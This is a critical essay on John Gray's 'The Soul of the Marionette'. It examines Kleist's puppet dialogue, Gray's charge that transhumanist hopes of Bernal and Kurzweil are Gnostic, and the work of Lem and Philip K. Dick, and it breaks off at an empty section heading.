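# John Gray's "The Soul of the Marionette": freedom, Gnosticism and machines

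## What does the book ask, and why does it begin with a puppet?

In *The Soul of the Marionette: A Short Inquiry into Human Freedom* (2015), the British philosopher John Gray examines what people want when they say they want to be free. He starts from an 1810 essay on puppets by the German writer Heinrich von Kleist, then turns to surveillance, artificial minds and the hope of leaving the body behind. He argues that many modern believers in science have unknowingly adopted an ancient religion, Gnosticism, whose followers saw the material world as a badly made prison from which special knowledge could free the human spirit.

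Gray is emeritus professor of European thought at the London School of Economics, where he taught until 2008. He became known as a political theorist, with books on John Stuart Mill, Friedrich Hayek and Isaiah Berlin. His politics moved from the left to the New Right and later towards New Labour and the greens. In *Straw Dogs* (2002) he attacked the belief in progress, which he regards as a remnant of Christianity. David Bromwich, who reviewed *The Soul of the Marionette* for The New York Review of Books in 2015, dates the decisive change in Gray's tone and subject to the years after 2001.

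The book has twenty short chapters in three parts: ten in "The Faith of Puppets", seven in "In the Puppet Theatre" and three in "Freedom for Über-Marionettes". Many chapters retell other people's stories, poems or scientific speculation. In Jennifer Schaffer's interview for VICE, *Through Flaws in the Machine, Robots May Develop "Souls"*, Gray likened the style to Pascal's *Pensées*, a collection of fragments, and said that each chapter can stand alone. The reviewer for Prospect called the result "less an argument than a kind of commonplace book", and Bromwich finds that Gray's recent books are largely "an anthology of quotations and paraphrases". Gray's own position is therefore hard to identify. He often uses a borrowed story to suggest a claim that he never quite makes in his own voice, starting with the puppet.

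Gray told VICE that he wanted to ask "What kind of freedom do we think we want", and whether we would want it if we had it. He said the book is not really about "traditional philosophical issues of free will and metaphysics", so readers won't learn from it whether physical causes settle all our choices in advance.

### Kleist's dialogue

Gray (2015) begins *El alma de las marionetas*, the book's Spanish edition, with a puppet, which most people would choose as an image of unfreedom. Someone else's will directs everything a puppet does. Anyone aware of living that way would find it unbearable, but feeling unfree requires self-awareness, which a puppet lacks. Kleist reversed the usual image and treated the puppet as free. Bromwich quotes Gray's claim that Kleist's essay "upsets everything modern humankind believes about itself".

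Kleist (1777–1811) came from a Prussian military family, failed at every conventional career and left seven plays and eight stories. He printed the essay, which is really a short dialogue, in his own Berlin newspaper over four days in December 1810, less than a year before he killed himself. In Peter Wortsman's English translation, Kleist's *On the Theater of Marionettes* (2009), the narrator runs into Herr C., the principal dancer of the local opera, and asks why he keeps going to the puppet show in the marketplace. Herr C. answers that a dancer could learn from it. He explains that every movement has a centre of gravity. The operator guides only that point, usually in a straight line, and the limbs swing after it in curves, like pendulums. The mechanics are simple, but Herr C. also calls this line the path of the dancer's soul and doubts that an operator can find it without dancing himself.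 He then supposes that even this last trace of mind could be removed, so that a crank could produce the dance.

Such a puppet's advantage over a living dancer is that it would never be guilty of "affectation", the word used in another English version, Kleist's *On the Marionette Theatre* (2017). Herr C. says affectation appears when the soul, or moving force, is anywhere other than the movement's centre of gravity. When a ballerina playing Daphne looks back at Apollo, her soul is in the small of her back. When a young man playing Paris hands Venus the apple, his soul is in his elbow, which Herr C. finds frightful to see. A puppet cannot make this mistake because the operator controls only its centre of gravity. It is also practically weightless, so it brushes the ground like an elf, while a human dancer has to stop and rest there.

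Such blunders have been unavoidable, Herr C. says, ever since we ate from the Tree of Knowledge. Paradise is shut, and we must travel round the world to see whether it is open at the back. The narrator refuses to believe that a jointed doll could be more graceful than a human body, so Herr C. refers him to the third chapter of Genesis. A little later, Herr C. describes how, after he beat a nobleman's son at fencing, the family led him out to face a bear. The bear parried every real thrust with a small movement of its paw. When he feinted, it stood still and looked him in the eye as though it could read his soul. Herr C. was soon dripping with sweat. In *Nothing New under the Sun*, his review of Gray's book, Stephen Cave says the moral for Gray and Kleist is that animals simply act, while people guess and second-guess, and their cleverness makes them clumsy.

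From this Herr C. concludes that living things have more grace the less they engage in conscious reflection. But grace returns once knowledge has passed through infinity, which he compares to the image in a concave mirror. As an object moves in front of the mirror, its image recedes to an infinite distance and then suddenly appears close before us again. Grace is therefore purest in a body that has either no consciousness or an infinite one, "in the puppet or in the god". The narrator asks whether we must then eat from the Tree of Knowledge again to fall back into innocence. Herr C. replies that of course we must, and that this is the last chapter of the history of the world.

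Gray retells most of this fairly and quotes it at length, but he leaves out the narrator's own story. A youth of about sixteen, drying his foot after bathing, saw in a mirror that he looked like the famous statue of a boy pulling a thorn from his foot. The narrator had noticed it too, but he laughed and told the youth he was seeing things. The youth blushed and raised his foot again to prove it. He tried ten times or more, and each attempt was funnier than the last. From then on he spent whole days at the mirror, and within a year his charm had gone. This is the only case in the dialogue of a human being who has grace and loses it. In Gray's version the bear story serves to persuade a sceptic, but in Kleist's the sceptic has already supplied the best evidence for the other side before he hears about the bear.

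Gray also leaves out Herr C.'s remarks on artificial legs. Herr C. says that English craftsmen make them for people who have lost their own, and that the wearers can dance, within a narrow range, with an ease that would astonish any thoughtful observer. The omission seems odd, since Gray writes so much about joining people to machines. Gray also changes the scene with the bear. He has Herr C. defending himself against it, but in Kleist the bear is fastened to a post and Herr C. attacks it.

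### Release from having to choose

Gray argues that modern thinkers treat freedom as a relation between human beings. Negative freedom is the absence of human obstacles to doing what one wants or might want. Some philosophers call people free only when they also act as a rational being would. Others mean self-government, which people exercise as members of a community or state that decides how it will be run. A tyrant could end any of these freedoms. As Gray reads him, Kleist meant a freedom that a tyrant might not even notice, usually called inner freedom, which is a state of the soul in which all conflict has stopped.

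Gray finds this idea of freedom in many places. The ancient Stoics said that a slave could be freer than a master at war with himself. Daoists in China imagined a sage who responds to events without weighing alternatives, and believers in one God have held that freedom lies in obeying his will. Mystics of many traditions have looked for freedom beyond ordinary consciousness. Gray says that all these people want, above everything, to be rid of having to choose. They see choice as a burden, and the need to deliberate as a symptom of a divided self.

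Bromwich distrusts the word "choice". He points out that it has become such a convenient metaphor for freedom that people silently put "consumer" in front of it, and he wishes Gray had looked harder at the commercial powers that profit from this. The warning is fair, but the Stoic's trouble was a conflict with himself, which having fewer options would not have resolved.

Gray partly accepts the objection that people who want to stop choosing really want a master. He says many human beings have wanted one, and many still do. In his view, the wish to choose for oneself may be universal, but it is far from the strongest wish people have, and they often put food and a place to live ahead of it. He told VICE more bluntly, "All human beings want many things more than they want freedom." He distinguishes these people from the seekers of inner freedom, who do not mind what kind of government they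 live under as long as it leaves them alone to turn inward. Gray admits that this looks selfish, but thinks it reasonable when no political order seems likely to last, as in the last centuries of the ancient world and perhaps again today.

The claim that people want other things more than freedom is weaker than it sounds. A hungry man who gives up his vote for bread shows that hunger is urgent, but he may still value his vote highly and have no wish to be relieved of choosing. Hunger also drives people to give up friends and music, and that doesn't make the love of friends a myth. Gray's examples do count against the view that people always put freedom first. To show that some people want release from choice for its own sake, he has to rely on the Stoics, the Daoists and the mystics, who are good evidence for it but were always a minority.

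Gray does not simply take their side either. Bromwich recalls that in *Straw Dogs* Gray asked what was so admirable in being "ruled by a need for peace of mind". The reviewer for Prospect notes that, for Gray, "inner conflict" makes human beings distinctive, rather than consciousness or free will. If that is right, a person who reached complete inner freedom would have lost what made them human. By the last page Gray tells his readers to shoulder "the burden of choice" after all.

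### From grace to freedom

Gray adds the idea that puppets are freer than people. In Kleist's German original, *Über das Marionettentheater*, Herr C. says that puppets move better than we do. Kleist writes about grace, which he calls *Anmut* and *Grazie*, and never uses the word *Freiheit* (freedom). The adjective "free" appears only once, in the story that Gray leaves out, where an invisible force settles like an iron net over the "free play" of a youth's gestures.

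The poet Friedrich Schiller, whose writings on beauty influenced much of Kleist's vocabulary, had already linked weightlessness with freedom. Angelika Künne, in *Heinrich von Kleists Aufsatz ‚Über das Marionettentheater‘ und seine „Verrückung“*, quotes a letter of February 1793 in which Schiller called a bird in flight the most fitting picture of weight overcome, and remarked that people often use the power to defeat gravity as a symbol of freedom. Kleist's weightless puppets fit that description well. But Schiller was writing about the appearance of freedom, which a thing can have without being free.

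Kleist's letters are strong evidence against Gray's presentation of the puppet's enviable freedom as Kleist's own view. Tim Mehigan's *Über das Marionettentheater* (2011), a chapter of his book on Kleist and Kant, traces the image to May 1799, when the young Kleist wrote that to live without a plan, "a puppet on the wires of fate", was so contemptible that he would rather be dead. In April 1801 he wrote that we think ourselves free while chance leads us by a thousand finely spun threads. He may have changed his mind by 1810, but the one time he spelled out the comparison in his letters, he used the puppet to describe a degrading lack of freedom.

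Kleist aside, moving without hesitation hardly seems enough to make someone free. A man who sneezes does not hesitate, and neither does an addict reaching for the bottle or a well-drilled soldier obeying a criminal order. The puppet is an even weaker example, because inner freedom is a state of mind and the puppet has no mind. The Stoic's slave has a mind that has come to rest, whereas the puppet lacks conflict only because it is incapable of it. Gray's opening remark works against him here, because if a thing must be aware of itself to feel unfree, it must presumably also be aware of itself to feel free.

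The bear is a better example for Gray than the puppet, because it has a mind of some kind and nothing in that mind gets in its way. It is also tied to a post in a farmyard, which makes it very much like the Stoic's slave, who is captive but inwardly at ease. Its opponent, like the slave's master, can go where he likes but is losing his composure. Gray leaves out the tether, though it illustrates his contrast better than anything else in the dialogue. It also shows a difficulty with this idea of freedom, since few people would call the bear free without qualification.

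Bromwich compares Kleist's paradox with an older one, from Denis Diderot's dialogue on acting. Diderot asked how an actor who moves between grief and gaiety, feeling neither, can win the audience's complete sympathy. He answered that the actor has mastered the emotions beforehand and can display them without effort. Bromwich concludes from both writers that an artist starts with the outward movement, and that people come closest to being themselves when reflex takes over. The comparison seems to help Gray less than it first appears, because Diderot's actor gained his ease by practice and is neither a puppet nor a god. If training can give a thinking person that kind of command, Herr C. has left out the most ordinary way to achieve grace, which is the training dancers do every day.

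Kleist may have meant the reader to notice the weaknesses in Herr C.'s argument. When Herr C. first brings up the Tree of Knowledge, the narrator laughs and thinks that a spirit can hardly go wrong where there isn't one, but he never raises this obvious objection aloud. After the bear story, Herr C. asks whether he believes it. The narrator says he absolutely does, and would believe it even from a stranger, because "it's so probable". Herr C. then announces how the history of the world will end, relying on the stories of a bear that can read a fencer's soul and a boy drying his foot.

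Martin Swales, in *Über das Marionettentheater; On the Marionette Theatre*, reads Kleist's dialogue as a sincere reflection on how self-consciousness strengthens our species but often reduces our physical grace. But his reading list includes a 1988 article by James Rushing that treats the piece as "ironic fiction" and has "The Limitations of the Fencing Bear" in its title. Dariusz Pakalski (2017), in *Paradox of Grace*, also considers the puppet's superiority a deliberate paradox, because human grace shows the state of a person's spirit and a puppet has no spirit. The critic Paul de Man counted the idea of regaining paradise through more consciousness among the most seductive delusions of the Romantic age. Scholars have not settled on a reading, and Sabine Gölz (2025), in *The Point of Kleist's "Über das Marionettentheater"*, says the text has remained an enigma for over two centuries. She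 offers a new solution, that the real marionette theatre is representation itself, working as an apparatus of control.

Gray notices the mockery and calls the dialogue teasingly enigmatic, but he still treats the opinions of the dancer, Herr C., as Kleist's own. This does little harm to the contrast between two kinds of freedom, which the Stoics and the Daoists would support even without Kleist. It matters more for Herr C.'s remark about Genesis, which Gray takes as a serious reference to the Gnostics, who approved of the first bite of the apple. If Herr C. is a comic figure with a theory, his remark is much weaker evidence that Kleist had the Gnostics in mind.

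## Why does Gray call hopes of uploading or redesigning the mind Gnostic?

Gray traces Herr C.'s remark about Genesis to the Gnostics, whose religion took shape at about the same time as Christianity. In Genesis, a serpent tempts Adam and Eve to eat the forbidden fruit, and God punishes them with a life of toil. In Gray's account, the Gnostics sided with the serpent. They believed that the god who forbade the fruit was only a demiurge, an inferior and tyrannical maker, and that the true God had vanished from the world. The serpent came to free Adam and Eve from slavery. Eating the fruit did make them fall into the dimness of everyday consciousness, but more knowledge might still bring them to a conscious innocence.

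Gray reduces Gnosticism to two beliefs: that human beings are sparks of consciousness trapped in matter, and that they can escape by acquiring a special kind of knowledge (*gnosis* in Greek). He says that the older religions of Egypt and India saw light and darkness as alternating, whereas the Gnostics condemned the world outright. They thought its maker was careless or malign, or perhaps senile, mad or long dead, and they took the human need to choose as proof of his bad workmanship. For them, real freedom meant leaving nature altogether and no longer having to choose.

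Gray argues that many people now believe science can explain human beings completely as matter, and so they reject free will. But they cannot give up the hope of being masters of their fate, so they believe science will somehow free the human mind from its natural limits. This is the old Gnostic faith in freedom through knowledge, and they hold it, in words Bromwich quotes, "without realizing the fact". Gray calls it the "predominant religion" in much of the world, a phrase Gene Callahan quotes in The American Conservative's *Who Pulls John Gray’s Strings?*. Bolder materialists think of people as "puppets on genetic strings", in the wording of Law & Liberty's *Is It All an Illusion?*. Gray says that if one of Kleist's puppets ever became aware of itself, Gnosticism would be its religion.

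Gray's argument is weakest where he treats hoping for mastery as inconsistent with denying free will. A chess program follows its code at every move and can still win, and a patient whose decisions all have causes can still take an antibiotic and recover. Many materialists also don't reject free will. The philosopher Daniel Dennett spent much of his career arguing that the kind of free will worth wanting is compatible with our decisions having causes.

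Bromwich objects that Gray is himself sceptical about free will, which "hardly qualifies him" to dismiss determinists without a respectful hearing. He also asks how far the determinism of sociobiology, a field Gray has drawn on, differs from scientific materialism. Gray has a partial answer. He holds that no advance in science will tell us whether people have free will, so he is at least less confident than the people he attacks. Also, on his account, denying free will doesn't make someone a Gnostic unless they also hope to escape, and he doesn't share that hope. But then denying free will adds very little to the charge of Gnosticism, since someone who believed in free will and wanted to upload his mind would fit the pattern just as well.

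### Bernal's fable

Gray's first case is J. D. Bernal (1901–1971), an influential British crystallographer, lifelong communist and winner of the Stalin Peace Prize. Gray says Bernal dreamed of cyborgs whose machine bodies surgeons would build, and later of an "erasure of individuality and mortality". In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil*, Bernal (1929) set out to predict humanity's struggles with nature, its own body and its own desires.

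In the chapter on the body, Bernal imagines an eminent physiologist who breaks his neck and, forced to choose between his body and his life, gives up his body and keeps his brain. In time this becomes normal. People spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in what Bernal calls a larval state, dancing, writing poetry and making love. Surgeons then move the brain to a short rigid cylinder, where it floats in fluid while an artificial heart and lungs supply it with blood and its nerves work instruments. The mechanised person lives for three hundred years, or perhaps a thousand. Next, brains join by wireless into compound minds that outlast their members, and synthetic parts gradually replace the living cells. Humanity may eventually become masses of atoms in space that communicate by radiation, and finally turn into light.

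Bernal's vision sounds only partly Gnostic. He calls the limbs of a civilised worker "mere parasites" and says the new life will keep "none of the substance and all of the spirit of the old". But his mechanised people want more contact with the material world, which a Gnostic who thought that world an evil prison would hardly want. He gives his cylinders periscopes, microscopes, chemical tasting organs and remote-controlled hands, and he remarks that only a Brahmin philosopher would care to exist as an isolated brain.

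Gray also overstates the loss of individuality in the compound minds, which Bernal says would "always preserve a certain individuality". In a later chapter Bernal is less sure. He thinks the ego would suffer, and he can't say whether all minds would become one. Bernal begins the sentence about light by saying that consciousness itself "may end or vanish", which fits poorly with the idea of saving a spark of consciousness. Gray quotes these words but does not comment on them.

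Bernal had also noticed the religious parallel. He says on his first page that the soul's future in paradise is giving way to the species' future in Utopia, and on his last that even the least religious people expect some superhuman event to perfect the universe or destroy it. He calls his account of the mechanised body a fable, and gives the whole scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He may have been wrong about all of it, but he is a poor example of someone who holds a religion without knowing it.

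### Kurzweil's patterns

Gray's other example is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who works at Google. Gray summarizes Kurzweil's Singularity as an explosive growth of knowledge that will let humans leave the material world and stop being biological organisms. Gray thinks Kurzweil has the same goal as Bernal but replaces surgery with uploading, the transfer of the information in a brain to a computer.

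Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, defines the Singularity more loosely, as a period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. But he also promises that "we will gain power over our fates", which is almost exactly the hope that Gray says materialists can't give up. He complains that our "version 1.0" bodies break down easily and need tiresome maintenance, and he finds much human thought derivative and petty. The Gnostics also complained that humans were badly made. Kurzweil says people will live as long as they want, which he calls subtly different from living for ever. But his health guides lose this distinction, and The New York Review of Books quotes one as promising readers that they can "live long enough to live forever".

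Kurzweil's sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, keeps his date of about 2045 and describes the event as a merger. He predicts that nanotechnology will connect our brains to layers of virtual neurons in the cloud, multiplying their computing power millions of times. This would extend the biological brain and leave it in place, which looks much less like an escape from matter.

Uploading is the harder test because the mind does leave the body. Kurzweil calls himself a "patternist". He says the particles in his brain and body change within weeks, but their pattern continues. On this view, an upload would move a mind from one piece of matter to another, since a pattern must exist in something. The Gnostic spark, by contrast, is foreign to matter and better off without it. The spark is also a single thing, whereas a pattern could be copied twice, leaving two people who both claim to be the same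 person.

Kurzweil helps Gray's case by claiming more than uploading requires. He says that patterns of information are "the fundamental reality", which makes matter little more than a container for them. A plainer materialist could hold that a mind is what a brain does, and that a good enough copy of the brain would do it too, without ranking information above matter. So the Gnostic comparison has some force against Kurzweil's own philosophy, but much less against the general idea of uploading.

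Kurzweil and the Gnostics also differ about God. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread through the universe until the universe wakes up, and Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* quotes his comment, "That's about as close to God as I can imagine." This God would be the material universe itself at the end of its development, whereas the Gnostics' God existed before the material world and had no part in making it.

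### The flawed maker

Gray's better objection doesn't depend on the comparison with Gnosticism. He argues that anyone who wants to create a higher species will have to rely on existing humans, who "have too little self-knowledge" to make a higher version of themselves, in a sentence from *The Soul of the Marionette* that Bottum quotes in his review for Books & Culture. Gray says much the same about thinking machines, whose makers will be animals with minds "stuffed with nonsense and delusion".

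*The Soul of the Marionette by John Gray*, a review for a Scottish library service, cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, and Timothy Wilson's book *Strangers to Ourselves*, as evidence that people are often wrong about their own motives. The reviewer admits that Gray exaggerates when he says that no human being knows why they act as they do, but the objection doesn't depend on that exaggeration. It also casts the engineer as the demiurge, a bungling maker whose creatures will have to live with his mistakes.

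Gray says that secular believers have not noticed this flaw in their plans, but Bernal discussed it in 1929, in a chapter called "The Devil". Bernal writes that the devil is the hardest enemy to deal with because "he is inside ourselves, we cannot see him", and that psychology was hardly more advanced than physics in Aristotle's time. He also predicted that surgeons would alter the body before anyone knew how this affected the mind, and that the result might "wreck the whole organism". In a 1968 foreword, he still thought this chapter the most important in the book. He hoped that a better psychology would solve the problem, but had none to offer.

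Kurzweil quotes a related doubt from the AI researcher Douglas Hofstadter, who wondered whether our brains are too weak to understand themselves, as a giraffe's brain is. Kurzweil replies that scientists have already modelled neurons and sizeable regions of the brain. That may answer Hofstadter, but Gray has a different worry. An engineer with a complete wiring diagram might reproduce a vain man perfectly and still not see vanity as a fault, especially if the engineer was vain too.

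If Gray means that flawed makers can never produce anything better than themselves, he is wrong. Kurzweil recalls that Garry Kasparov scorned chess computers in 1992 and lost to one five years later. The programmers who built it could not have beaten him. Natural selection has no self-knowledge, yet it produced humans from bacteria. But there are no rules for deciding which of two species is higher, as there are for deciding who has won a game of chess.

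In *The new age of magical thinking*, a New Statesman essay, Gray (2024) put the objection more strongly. Transhumanists want to use technology to rid the species of its faults, and Gray asks who decides what the faults are. Stalin might have counted compassion for battlefield casualties as a fault, and corporations and organised crime would have their own lists. Gray concludes that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some human beings over others. C. S. Lewis had said nearly the same in *The Abolition of Man* in 1943.

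Bernal's book illustrates the danger well, although he did not entirely mean it as a warning. He thought that scientists and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might transform themselves and leave everyone else behind. The rest could keep the earth as a "human zoo", managed so cleverly that they would never know they were in one, an arrangement he said ought to please both sides.

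### Descent or resemblance

Gray writes as if modern hopes descended from ancient ones, and says that forgotten or repressed religion shapes secular thought. Resemblance alone can't show this descent, because most people dislike pain and dying, and two groups could easily dream of a life without bodies even if neither had heard of the other. Gray needs to show how the ideas passed from the ancient Gnostics to California.

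In the book, Gray notes that belief in magic was at its height in the Renaissance and that the founders of modern science shared it. Johannes Kepler was a mystic as well as an astronomer, and Isaac Newton practised alchemy and looked for hidden meanings in the Bible. The 2024 essay, a review of Anthony Grafton's history *Magus*, gives more examples of magic and technology overlapping. In 1546 the mathematician John Dee, who also claimed to converse with angels, amazed Cambridge with a giant mechanical beetle that carried an actor up to the heavens. The Russian mystic Nikolai Fedorov prophesied that technology would resurrect everyone who had ever lived, and he inspired the cosmists, who included the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. In America, the rocket engineer Jack Parsons was a disciple of the occultist Aleister Crowley. Gray concludes that Silicon Valley's futurists are the magicians'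 heirs, whether they know it or not.

Some of the people who built rockets really did draw on this tradition, but it is one of magicians and mystics, and Gray never mentions Gnosticism in the essay. He ends it with the Renaissance philosopher Pico della Mirandola, in whose work mankind is told that "you determine your nature by your own free will". Pico thinks choice makes human beings splendid, whereas the Gnostics in Gray's book think it is a defect and long to be rid of it. Gray has therefore traced Silicon Valley's ideas to two traditions that disagree about freedom, the subject of his book.

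Sherbert (2024), in a Toronto thesis, instead treats transhumanism as a secular form of Christianity that keeps its hope of abolishing death and its godlike view of humanity. Christians traditionally expect to rise again in a new body. That suits Kurzweil rather better than a religion of escape from bodies does, since his book includes a section on "Human Body Version 3.0".

The political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who had fled Austria after the Nazis took over, called modern thinkers Gnostics before Gray did, in *The New Science of Politics* (1952). He meant people who claimed to know the course of history and tried to build paradise within it, and he included Puritans, Marxists and Nazis. Revolutionaries want to rule the world, which makes them an awkward match for the ancient Gnostics, who wanted to leave it. Gray's examples fit better, since people who hope to live in a computer or turn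 into light are at least trying to escape something. By the 1970s Voegelin thought he had perhaps given Gnosticism too much attention, and he added magic and the apocalyptic tradition as sources of these movements.

Scholars of antiquity have questioned the category of Gnosticism itself. In *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996), the historian of religion Michael Allen Williams proposed abandoning it because the groups called Gnostic disagreed about too much, and because many of their writings do not fit the usual picture of them as haters of the body and the world. He suggested a narrower label for texts that draw their story from the Bible and in which a lesser being makes the world. The serpent is not always a liberator in these texts. In the *Secret Book of John*, one of the best known, Christ says he got Adam and Eve to eat, and the serpent teaches them wicked desire. Gray's longest sample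 of Gnostic teaching in the opening chapters of *The Soul of the Marionette* comes from an Egyptian banker in Lawrence Durrell's *Avignon Quintet*, a series of novels published from 1974.

If Williams is right, Gray could still use his two beliefs as his own definition of Gnosticism and ask who holds them today, but he could no longer claim that an ancient religion has conquered the modern world. A looser label is also easier to apply to anyone, and Bottum applies it to Gray. He thinks Gray accepts the Gnostics' low opinion of nature and rejects only their way of escaping it.

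The idea of a repressed religion is also difficult to test, because anyone who denies having a religion behaves just as Gray would expect of someone who has repressed one. *Liberal portions of blame*, a Times Higher Education article on one of his earlier books, complains that he explains secular humanism as a Freudian return of the repressed and ignores the serious objections to this. Kurzweil says openly that he grew up in a religion of "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas", so he doesn't seem to have repressed his. He cheerfully compares computer code to Harry Potter's spells, but adds that technology, unlike a conjuring trick, keeps its power after everyone has learned the secret. This is an important difference from *gnosis*, which saved only the people who possessed it.

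Gómez-Marín goes further than Gray and, in *The false religion of transhumanism*, calls the movement a death cult that would sacrifice our species to a post-human one. Transhumanists describe more ordinary aims. Hughes (2007), in *H+ and Religion*, quotes a definition of transhumanism as the use of science to improve human abilities and to reduce such things as stupidity, disease, ageing and "involuntary death". People can object to disease without believing that a wicked creator made the world. And because the definition opposes only "involuntary" death, people would still decide for themselves when to die, a choice that a Gnostic who found choosing a burden would not welcome.

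Even if Gray is right that these hopes descend from Gnosticism, they could still be sound. Gray quotes John Maynard Keynes's remark that Newton was the last of the magicians, but Newton's interest in magic doesn't discredit the law of gravitation. In the essay, Gray even concedes that science has "no preordained limit" in overcoming our biological frailties, and that some people may put off death indefinitely. He denies only that science will end human conflict, so people who no longer age could still die in a war. Kurzweil could accept all of this without giving up his plans.

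The religious origin of these hopes is a reason to examine the evidence for them more closely. Kurzweil offers a good deal of evidence, and reports that by the time of his 2024 book a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That strongly supports his forecasts about computers, but it doesn't show whether an uploaded mind would be conscious or would still be the same person.

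## Is anyone in control? Lem, Philip K. Dick and surveillance

The Gnostics could blame the demiurge for the human condition. Gray keeps their picture of people as puppets but drops the puppeteer. "Human beings may behave like puppets," he writes in a line that Kirkus Reviews quotes, "but no one is pulling the strings". He adds that we have no clear insight into what moves us, so we can't claim to be pulling the strings ourselves. Bromwich replies that this last claim is "anything but a fact". He points out that if we know we are split, as Gray says we are, we have some insight.

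Gray may mean only that nobody directs the whole of history, which is easy to believe. If he means that nobody directs other people, the claim is harder to accept, because employers direct their employees. He explores the question through two science-fiction writers, Stanisław Lem and Philip K. Dick, and then turns to real surveillance.

### An ocean nobody understands

In *Solaris* (1961), the Polish novelist Lem imagines a planet whose ocean seems to be a single living thing. Scientists first suspect this when they find it correcting the planet's orbit around two suns. A century of research then fills libraries with classifications of the shapes the ocean forms, but nobody can say what any of them is for. After the crew of a research station bombard it with X-rays, it sends them figures from their memories. The psychologist Kris Kelvin wakes to find his wife, who killed herself years earlier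 after he left her. She doesn't know she is a copy. He tricks her into a rocket and launches it, and another copy arrives. Nobody discovers whether the ocean intends this as a gift, a punishment or an experiment, or intends anything by it.

Gray uses the planet as a picture of a world that knowledge cannot master. It suits him because Lem's scientists have plenty of knowledge but get almost no power from it. One of them says that people who travel into space are really looking for mirrors. But their failure with one strange ocean is weak evidence about the rest of nature, since doctors, for example, understood smallpox well enough to eradicate it.

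In his review for The American Conservative, Callahan says that Lem's ocean anticipates something like the Gaia hypothesis, which Gray invokes with approval. The British scientist James Lovelock proposed in the 1970s that living things and their surroundings form a single system that keeps the earth fit for life. Critics thought this gave the planet a purpose, so Lovelock and Andrew Watson built a simple computer model called Daisyworld. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm the imaginary planet, while white ones reflect sunlight and cool it. As the sun grows brighter, the white daisies spread and hold the temperature fairly steady without any purpose.

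Lovelock's planet is therefore an odd match for Lem's, since Lovelock was explaining how the earth works and Lem's scientists can explain almost nothing. Gray also goes further than Daisyworld allows when he calls climate change "a sign of the planet healing itself". Callahan asks how he knows that it isn't a sign of decline, or something that doesn't matter to the planet. Daisyworld shows how a system can regulate itself without a mind, but "healing" implies that the planet has a proper state to return to. Gray denies that anyone controls human history, yet he seems to bring back a benevolent controller in his account of the climate.

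Near the end of the novel, Kelvin wonders about a god who is flawed by nature. This god can't foresee what his creations will do, and he wants to free himself from matter but can't. A colleague suggests Manichaeism, an ancient religion close to Gnosticism in which good and evil powers are at war, but Kelvin says his god has nothing to do with good and evil. Dick also arrived at the idea of a trapped maker, but in a much stranger way.

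### Dick's counterfeit world

Philip K. Dick (1928–1982) had written about thirty novels, many about people who discover that their world is fake, when he had a series of visions in February and March 1974. They began when he saw a golden fish necklace in bright sunlight and learned that early Christians had used the sign. He came to believe that he had found himself in Rome in about AD 70 and that another mind had entered his own. According to Frequencies, an online collection of essays on spirituality, he spent his last eight years writing his *Exegesis*, more than 8,000 pages of notes on these experiences.

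He also used the visions in the novel *VALIS* (1981), where he splits himself into a fairly sceptical Phil Dick and a mystic named Horselover Fat, whose friends suspect that he is hallucinating. Dick never settled on one explanation for them. His biographer Lawrence Sutin, quoted in an essay on Techgnosis, calls indeterminacy "the central characteristic" of the episode.

One of Dick's longest attempts at a theology is the 1978 essay "Cosmogony and Cosmology", reprinted in *The Shifting Realities of PK Dick*. A primal God, whom he calls the *Urgrund* (German for "primal ground"), wants to see himself and builds a device, the "artifact", that projects our world as a kind of mirror. The artifact doesn't know what it is and takes itself for God. Its world is a counterfeit, and the human beings inside it carry fragments of the real God, who has lost his memory. "Behind the counterfeit universe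 lies God," Dick writes, and a few lines later he adds that "it is God who is estranged from God".

Gray quotes these lines to show that Dick is an archetypal Gnostic. Dick thought he had improved on Gnosticism because his model has no evil god, only a limited machine doing its best. But he couldn't maintain this view, and later in the essay he calls the artifact "a brutal tyrant that is not even alive".

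Gray finds Dick's belief in salvation through time modern. Dick hoped to escape the world, but he also expected it to evolve towards a higher state. Gray thinks all modern philosophies of human emancipation through history are "garbled versions" of the Christian story, and he finds the same story in Dick.

Dick's writing mostly bears this out. In *Tractates Cryptica Scriptura* (1981), the appendix to *VALIS*, he describes a passage within time from an Age of Iron, pictured as a Black Iron Prison, to an Age of Gold. He dates the change to August 1974, the month in which Richard Nixon resigned. But he also says that real time stopped in AD 70 and started again in 1974, which makes the true date AD 103 instead of 1978. This treats the nineteen centuries in between as counterfeit history, which gives little support to the idea of progress.

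Dick differs even more from Gray's other modern Gnostics in what he thinks people can do for themselves. Kurzweil thinks engineers will free us, whereas Dick says only the Holy Spirit can give us the saving knowledge, and that "We cannot find it on our own". Dick has the Gnostic hope, but not the faith in human mastery that Gray considers the modern form of Gnosticism.

Gray's main objection concerns the veil of illusion. If an all-powerful God made it, he must have wanted it there. If a demiurge made it, the true God failed to prevent this and so is not all-powerful. Callahan recognises this as the old problem of evil in new terms and credits Gray with spotting it in Dick.

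Gray quotes Dick's 1975 speech *Man, Android and Machine* on the veil's power to restore itself. In the same speech, Dick accepts that God wants the veil and says that it "serves a benign purpose". He compares our condition to a winter sleep before a metamorphosis. In the 1978 essay, he suggests that the artifact is a teaching machine. It teaches its pupils to rebel against it, which their suffering eventually drives them to do. It can't teach this by ordering them to rebel, because they would then be obeying it.

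Further on, Dick demands to know why a God who could end suffering doesn't end it. He guesses that the machine has overpowered its maker, or that God has to work in secret so that the machine won't become crueller. Perhaps God is like a fireman who can't leave a burning building to water one dying flower. None of this satisfies him for long. He then states Gray's problem, that God created everything and evil is part of everything, so in monotheism "there is no escape from this argument". Adding a second god doesn't help, because that god's origin would also need explaining. "We just don't know," he concludes, having already told the reader that he is at the end of his rope.

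Dick prefers the idea that evil belongs to the earlier stages of a god who is still developing. This god isn't all-powerful, or isn't yet, so Dick can accept Gray's second alternative without much difficulty. The objection would be a more serious problem for an orthodox believer.

Dick has a worse problem, which is that his account of suffering changes during the essay. Early on he says that the goal justifies the pain. Later he compares looking for a purpose in suffering to looking for one in a counterfeit coin, and he admits that the comparison with a teaching machine no longer works. He still ends cheerfully, with a vision of a cosmic board game and the score "Evil zero; Good infinity".

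### Hidden rulers and real watchers

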